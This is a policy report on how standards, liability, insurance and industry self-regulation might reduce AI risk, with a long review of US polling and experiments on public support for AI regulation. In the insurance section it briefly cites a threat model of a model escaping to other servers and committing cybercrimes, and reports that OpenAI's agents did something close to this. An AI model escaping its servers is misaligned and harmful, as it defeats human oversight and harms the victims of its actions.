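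Standards make it easier for customers to ask suppliers how they manage AI risks. A supplier certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing those risks, can show every customer the same certificate instead of answering a different questionnaire from each. Ganapini and Butalid expect such certificates to become essential, as they say cybersecurity certificates already are. But the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures in place, not that a particular model is safe.

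Liability can cover harm to people who never bought the product, so it is the most direct way to charge a company for the other $15 million. It works best when a court can trace the harm. Investigators can usually connect a car crash to a faulty part, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still disagree about how social media's recommendation systems have affected users, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. A court can read the conversation in which a model gave a patient bad medical advice, but if thousands of models slightly worsen hiring decisions, a rejected applicant may never know they have grounds to sue.

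The number of AI lawsuits against American companies rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher (Insurance Journal, 2026). Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and similar personal harms 10.2%. These suits give companies a reason to check where their training data came from and how they handle personal information, but they give developers much less reason to worry about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

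### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into an expense in this year's budget. In the invented example, an insurer that covered the full $25 million and based its price only on the average loss would charge $1.25 million a year without the control and $500,000 with it, so the control would cut the company's bill by $750,000. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company had the control, it would charge the same either way, and the company would have no reason to spend the $400,000. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

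*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers do enough to reduce harm to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research. He argues that insurers can reduce harm only where something already leads companies to take too little care and the insurer has the means and motive to correct it.

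One such distortion is the limit on liability when a disaster costs more than the company is worth. If the company in the example is worth only $12 million, the control saves it at most $360,000 a year, so it rejects the control even though it is legally liable for all the damage. It also will not choose to insure itself against debts it would never have to pay. Trout therefore thinks the law must require insurance in such cases, and he cites research on drilling companies in which compulsory insurance improved results.

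An insurer then has to influence what the company does. It can inspect the company, make cover conditional on certain practices, leave the company to pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it. Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers, for example, set up an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements on paper rather than reduce risk.

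Trout thinks insurers can help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders, and less with harm to a company's own customers, who can already take their business elsewhere. One of his examples is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something close to this at Hugging Face a year later, although Trout had in mind losses above $100 million. Insurance is less useful against deliberate harm, because nobody can buy cover for an attack they intend to commit.

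Frontier AI easily meets the condition that companies have reasons to take too little care. One reason is competition, and another is that a developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with rivals that didn't. Trout adds that young companies tend to have overconfident founders, and that a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them.

It is much less certain that insurers could correct this, and Trout doesn't expect them to do so without help. He would prefer one specialised insurer to cover a few leading developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would require developers to buy this cover and stop them from using an insurer that they owned individually. So legislators would have to create the market for the approach that sounds most like business. A mutual owned by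 the leading developers would also invite accusations of regulatory capture, particularly if smaller competitors later had to meet its terms.

Pricing the insurance is also a problem. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable record, or a precise model, for calculating the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer could still demand good practices without knowing the exact odds, but would have more trouble deciding how large a discount to give for each one.

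### How insurers responded in 2026

So far, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI risk than in managing it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a company's general liability policy. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions define generative AI to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

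The insurer Berkley had already written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It removes coverage for almost any use of AI, and even for a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

Nobody knows how many policies now contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead. Other policies may still cover some losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of an AI failure on a logistics platform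 that disrupts a supply chain, where cyber or property insurance might cover the resulting losses.

An exclusion can make a company more careful, because it can no longer pass the loss to its insurer. But the company also loses an outsider who might have inspected its systems and rewarded it for improving them. If it can't afford to pay for the harm, its victims may get nothing.

The exclusions may be a step toward better insurance. Insurers once wrote policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, so they sometimes had to pay for losses they hadn't priced. They then added exclusions, and later sold separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI is following a similar path. Lam also argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some companies at all. For now, the exclusions are better evidence that insurers take AI risk seriously than that insurance makes AI safer.

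### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

Companies told that safety is good business may conclude that they can write their own rules and judge their own compliance. The American chemical industry tried a form of self-regulation after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

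*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

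The researchers used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one statistical model, but membership had no significant effect in another that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made things worse, but they found no sign that it had helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could easily have pointed to real progress and credited the programme.

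Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise both models. The first did not account for companies choosing to join, and the second relied on the few plants that changed status and on unreliable data about output. But when they corrected for companies' choice to join, they also found that membership did not reduce pollution on average.

The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a reduction of about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates suggest the programme helped.

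The business case is one possible explanation for the difference, though the studies did not test it. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant. A company could therefore save money by using other members' advice on preventing explosions, but to use advice on cutting emissions it might have had to pay for cleaner air that mostly benefited its neighbours.

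The programme's reputation could also improve whether or not air quality did. According to King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Investors rewarded the companies for looking safer, and they may do the same when an AI developer makes a safety announcement. The chemical industry's example doesn't show whether AI developers kept their own voluntary promises, but it does show why a promise alone is weak evidence.

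After the pollution study, the industry added outside checks and a system for disciplining members. King thinks these changes helped, and cites evidence that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and found no significant effect on accidents. This is a reason not to rely on certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

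Responsible Care is strong evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence against the business case as a whole. Its early members faced almost no penalty for ignoring the codes, whereas customers can cancel contracts, insurers can raise premiums and courts can award damages. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the one that American nuclear operators set up, which another scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had few companies and limited competition, and its association could report a bad plant to a federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has a comparable role. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would help create one.

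## Whether voters divide by party over AI risk

Laws that hold companies responsible for harm to outsiders need votes, so it matters whether the public divides over AI as politicians have. Democrats and Republicans worry about AI in similar numbers, and most people in both parties want safety rules. They disagree much more about whom to trust to regulate AI. Few people name AI as their most important issue, though a majority told exit pollsters in 2026 that AI or data centres had been a big factor in their vote.

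### Concern about AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. Only about one in ten in each party were more excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

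Democrats and Republicans reached the same level of concern about AI in 2025 from opposite directions. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had consistently been more concerned, but their share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 figures could therefore show a lasting agreement, or a temporary match as Democratic concern rises and Republican concern falls.

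A newer poll suggests that Democrats may have overtaken Republicans in their concern about AI. In June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The comparison with Pew is rough because the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, while Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample and wider for each party, so chance may explain part of the nine-point gap. Concern differed much more by age than by party. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over.

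Democrats are also more worried about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

This gap could have little to do with politics if Democrats simply work in jobs that AI affects more. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, tested a similar explanation for party differences in AI use at work, using Gallup's panel of American workers. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. Education and jobs explained Democrats' higher use. The difference became statistically insignificant after the researchers accounted for education, and when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries,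 Republicans used AI more.

Through 2025 the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how likely they thought they were to lose a job to AI. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared, and education and occupation did not account for it. The gap is small and recent, but it suggests that Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs may be starting to expect different things from AI.

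Fear of an AI catastrophe is common in both parties, at least when pollsters ask about it directly. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. In each state, 54% to 60% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity, slightly fewer than the 60% to 65% of all voters. But "could eventually" is a weak enough claim that someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can agree with it, as can someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years.

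### Support for safety rules

Large majorities in both parties favour government rules for AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents supported keeping the rules. Most adults (79%) also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

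In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the United States' lead over China, a choice that politicians who oppose regulation often say Americans have to make. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Swartz says in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but that more of them supported it than opposed it.

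A year earlier, the company had asked a milder version of the question, about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party supported stricter rules then. For 2026, Swartz claims only that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support, or Republicans may have changed their minds during the year.

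The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two approaches at a time or say they weren't sure. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, which Trump had chosen, by 65% to 22%.

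In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points compared with nine in Gallup's survey. The two results are compatible, because a Republican can want to keep the existing rules without wanting more of them. The Annenberg question also asked people to judge the government's record while Trump was president, which gave his supporters a reason to say it had done enough.

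| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |

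A majority of Republicans took the pro-regulation side every time. Republican voters are therefore closer to Democratic voters on AI rules than Trump has been to Democrats in Congress. This agreement may weaken, as it did among state legislators, once there is a specific bill with a cost and a sponsor.

### Trust in whoever regulates

In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Republicans, 54% did, compared with 36% of Democrats. The pattern nearly reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Anderson and Bishop note that Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Majorities in both parties distrusted China.

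Republicans had more faith than Democrats in the American regulator, even though they are more sceptical of regulation. They were probably thinking of the Trump administration when they answered. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, but a single survey can't show that.

The Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24%, who thought the two would have done about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that AI has yet to become a party issue, but the gap is still far larger than any in the table above, where no question named a politician.

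Some smaller differences fit the same pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans supported national-security testing by the government and export controls more than Democrats did, while 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported government-led safety standards. Democrats may have disliked the idea of Trump's officials testing models, or Republicans may like anything to do with security, whoever is president.

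This matters for bills that give power to an official, such as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Until January 2029, the Secretary will normally be someone Trump chose. A Democratic voter could support that power but not want Trump's appointee to hold it.

Independent testers might avoid part of the problem. In Gallup's survey, which let people pick more than one answer, 72% of adults thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% chose the government, and 37% chose the company itself. Those figures cover the whole public, so they don't show whether Democrats and Republicans would accept the same experts, and Sacks has already objected to METR.

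### How much AI mattered in the 2026 elections

The 56% figure from NBC News's exit poll for the November elections combines the 23% of voters who called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress with the 33% who called it a "major" factor. The outlets that reported the figure describe the issue differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* calls it data centres, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls it AI data centres, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* calls it AI and data centres. Under any of these descriptions, a voter who was angry only about her electricity bill could have answered "crucial".

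CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably the same evidence as NBC's. In 2025 the survey company SSRS conducted one poll for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC (CBS News, 2025), and the similar results suggest that NBC and CBS shared their interviews again in 2026. AP's version in 2026 covered more than 100,000 voters, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Small differences between outlets can come from timing, because the earliest numbers come out before pollsters have adjusted them to match the election results (Edwards-Levy, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, 2025).

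The 56% is also well below the figures for some other issues. Voters could call any number of issues major, and about nine in ten said this of the cost of living and of government corruption, according to the exit poll overview from CBS News (2026). Few voters chose AI when polls limited them to one or two issues. In an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% put AI first and another 3% put it second, while 46% chose the cost of living as one of their two.

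Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centres, argues that the 3% understates how much they mattered to voters. It points out that no one would have named data centres in 2024, and that voters dislike them mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, so someone who picked the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. This is a good argument that data centres mattered, but it makes the figures even weaker evidence about AI safety.

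A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Still, CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

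### Data centres and the choice of party

In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Among all opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting intention remained when the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

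This evidence still doesn't show that data centres won votes for Democrats. Some voters may have chosen a Democrat because they disliked Trump, and then adopted their candidate's view of data centres. High prices may also have turned some people against both data centres and the party in power. Voters had other reasons to reject Republicans too. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy.

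However, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack. Democrats may also have used the issue more where they expected to struggle, so they could have done worse even if the advertisements helped.

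Republican voters provide the clearest evidence that people can hold an opinion without voting on it. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for their own party. A Republican politician therefore has little reason to fear that supporters who want AI rules will desert him in a general election. He has more to fear in a primary, such as the one Doug Fiefia won in Utah, because supporters can replace him there without helping a Democrat.

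### How wording and sponsors change the results

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Support was highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, and lowest for national-security testing when voters were asked only whether they supported or opposed it. The policies differed as well as the wording, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

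A pair of questions about local data centres is more useful, because the proposed ban was identical in both. 57% of voters chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, but 38% chose it when the alternative came with guardrails. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could therefore truthfully make opposite claims about whether most voters want a ban. The guardrails included retraining for workers as well as safety requirements, so the drop doesn't show how much voters valued safety.

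Offering a neutral option also affects poll results. In early 2026 the Annenberg survey found that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In November's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed one in their community. Much of the apparent rise could come from how each poll treated undecided people, because 70% of those who took a side in the Annenberg survey were already opposed. The exit poll also covered only people who voted.

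Questions that ask people only to agree or disagree tend to show high support, partly because some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute found 86% support for a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Voters heard no arguments against the idea, and the question did not specify who would control the switch or what it would cost. The result is good evidence that voters don't object to shutting down a dangerous system, but much weaker evidence that they support the AI Kill Switch Act.

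Sponsors influence polls by choosing the questions and how to describe the answers. The AI Policy Institute calls pre-emption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. It adds that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority. But 50% chose to let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Together with the 16%, that makes 66% who seem willing to let a federal law eventually replace state rules. Both descriptions fit the answers, and the second would suit an industry group. The institute also claims in a heading that every oversight measure it tested cleared 65% among Republicans, although its text gives 61% for government-led standards.

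Another sponsor, Guardrails Action, had an even more direct interest because it campaigns for strong AI regulation. It worked with the progressive pollster Data for Progress on the three-state survey about human survival. About three-quarters of those voters, and about three in five of the Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs. The group's director used the result to warn candidates that they took the industry's support "at their own peril". People answering such a question know only one bad fact about an imaginary candidate, while on a real ballot they also see the candidate's party.

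Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, published an exit poll after the election. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that the poll found a 21-point advantage for Democrats on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. The figure may be accurate, but the group wants Democrats to keep opposing data centres and would have been less eager to publish an unfavourable result.

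The polls still have some value. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so it had no obvious reason to look for support for slower development. Annenberg is a university centre, and the AI Policy Institute chose the title *The AI Safety Majority*. All three found that most Republicans favoured some form of regulation. The exact percentages deserve much less confidence, especially when they come from a question that presents a single proposal without an argument against it.

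### A comparison with Germany

Opinion about AI rules can follow political lines without an American-style two-party conflict. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, before the European Union adopted its AI Act. They sorted respondents into left, right and other by voting intention, then built a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others.

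Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or too lenient. Awareness of those rules was more closely linked to how actively people looked for information about AI.

The study doesn't show that politics caused these opinions. The researchers' network allowed political views to influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse, so the study could not have found that worry about AI changed how someone planned to vote. The "other" group also combined people who didn't intend to vote with people whose answers the researchers couldn't classify. The survey does give reason not to blame Biden or Trump for every political difference over AI, because Germans already had such differences four months before Biden signed his order.

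## Whether frames and party cues change what people support

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else on a voter's mind, which polls can't do, because researchers decide at random who sees the message. In experiments on AI so far, messages have often changed people's beliefs about the technology a good deal but their views on regulating it only a little. No published experiment appears to have told some people, at random, that Democrats or Republicans back an AI safety rule and then measured support for the rule, though much of the dispute about how to present AI safety depends on whether such party cues change support.

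### Which rules people choose

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person saw nine pairs, covering AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one changed a proposal's chances of being chosen.

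People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred safety to innovation and governments to companies, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. About 39% of the whole sample failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed.

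Left–right ideology made little difference. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would favour government authority more strongly than people on the right, but the gap was modest. Beliefs about AI mattered more, with a stronger preference for safety among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly.

This suggests that AI safety doesn't start out as a left-wing preference, but it is weak evidence of what happens once politicians take sides. The proposals had no sponsor and no stated cost. The researchers measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, rather than party support. They also combined the answers from seven countries, so a party difference in the United States could disappear in the average. They varied the purpose of the rules but didn't test different arguments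 for the same rule.

Social position made more difference than ideology. Respondents with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these advantages. They also had a stronger preference for government over company authority, so they weren't simply hostile to regulation. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If it holds, polls of the general public may overstate how much safety appeals to the kind of people who run companies.

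### Messages change beliefs more than policy views

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested frames more directly, though on a different subject. Some of their 2,142 American participants read a short text about how AI can save energy and help monitor the environment, while others read about how much electricity AI uses. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

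Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29. But on a scale of the same length, the negative text increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The positive text reduced it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point rise was significant only because the researchers, who had predicted an increase, tested for a change in that direction alone. The usual two-sided test would have put it just outside the standard threshold.

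The positive text had a much larger effect on one policy, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. This is probably because the text was about saving energy in buildings. An argument may work best for a policy that closely matches it. If so, someone who wants compulsory incident reporting would do better to describe an accident that a company hid than to say AI is dangerous.

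It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither messenger belonged to a party, so partisan messengers could still matter.

Another group of researchers found a similar pattern in a May 2024 study of about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, education and public safety. The article about risks lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.2 points. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.4 points and didn't significantly change support for regulation. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so it may have kept more careless participants.

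Shorter messages have even less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some people a single sentence warning that AI could bring dangers and even the end of humanity. Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such message. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk also changed beliefs only modestly.

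Views on regulation may move so little partly because most people already want it, which leaves few to persuade. People may also want rules for AI whether or not they expect it to do good, as they do for medicines. Either explanation would be a problem for an industry that hopes to reduce demand for regulation by advertising AI's benefits.

### Politicians' statements and petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It tested three versions of a statement from a fictitious politician. In one, he expected AI and automation to create jobs and promised to promote them. In another, he expected job losses and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, he called the future uncertain and promised to do both. A control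 group read no statement.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects did not differ significantly by country or political ideology. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic.

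None of the three statements made people significantly more willing to act. The researchers wrote a Change.org petition to match each statement, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed, and the researchers couldn't tell which statements the signers had read.

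Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people is too broad to apply directly to safety campaigns. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what such a campaign would say, did not significantly reduce signing. All the statements were about jobs, not dangerous models, and the experiment didn't vary the politician's party. Still, the experiment gives campaigners reason to doubt that people will do more if they are more worried.

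Legislators may respond differently from voters. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who also worked on the survey of state legislators, ran an earlier field experiment in which an AI think tank emailed more than 7,000 legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others offered expert information. Both attracted more interest than a plain message about the organisation, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. The researchers measured interest by actions such as whether someone in the legislator's office clicked a link. These actions are real behaviour in legislators' offices, but they are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

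### The missing test of party cues

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, came closest to testing party cues on AI policy. They randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI, then measured Americans' support for regulation. The messages concerned racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Their abstract doesn't include the results or specify whether any of the sources were Democrats or Republicans.

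Some polls include a party cue but don't measure its effect. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, told 747 Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. About seven in ten said the leaders should oppose it. To measure the effect of Trump's name, the group would have had to ask other Democrats, chosen at random, the same question without mentioning him.

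In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, instead removed the names from prominent people's quotations about AI and asked voters for their reactions. According to the institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with quotations from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those from Marc Andreessen. Outside a survey, people usually know who is speaking, and a Democrat who liked Hawley's words might like them less with his name attached. The institute also chose the quotations, and it opposes the pre-emption of state AI laws.

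Two experiments connect AI to a party but don't test support for a party's AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some participants that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had, and asked about a temporary ban on powerful AI, among other questions. Participants were given a reason to be angry with a party, but weren't told where either party stands on the ban.

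DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% compared with a neutral message, and the transcripts show that people who had read it argued back more. Outside evaluators might face the same problem. A Republican who has heard Sacks question METR's independence might give less weight to its tests. This is only an analogy, since distrusting a chatbot on economics is not the same as distrusting an auditor.

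Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a plan to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The trial could show whether people care about different effects of AI when they think of themselves as, say, workers or members of a culture. But it will add only a little to the evidence on frames and party cues, because it doesn't use party labels and has so few participants that it can reliably detect only fairly large differences between groups.

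### What party cues do on other subjects

Evidence from trade policy suggests that a party cue could change opinions of an AI bill, but it doesn't show by how much. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. People liked the agreement significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. A hypothetical trade deal is like an AI bill in that most people have no settled opinion of its contents.

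Party cues may have stronger effects in the laboratory than in real news, though. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used real news coverage instead of invented messages and found that most people barely changed their policy views. An invented message often contains little besides the party's position, while a news report usually explains the policy as well. This fits Tappin and Mckay's finding that policy information weakens the influence of cues. Party cues would therefore sway voters more on a bill they know only as "the Democrats' AI bill" than on one they know requires thirty days of outside testing.

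In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, a party's endorsement moved its supporters much less if they also learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced the party's position. Attacks on the AI super PACs might therefore not only embarrass the politicians who benefit from the PACs but also make those politicians' supporters less willing to follow them on AI. The same would apply to candidates who back safety rules and benefit from Anthropic's money.

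Party control may matter especially for pre-emption. *Concede or Resist?* reports two experiments with more than 1,000 local officials in the United States. The officials were much more opposed to a state government overriding local rules if the other party ran the state, and more willing to fight it, including in court. State officials might react in the same way to a federal law that overrides their AI rules. If so, opposition to pre-emption would shift from one party to the other whenever control of the White House or Congress changed.

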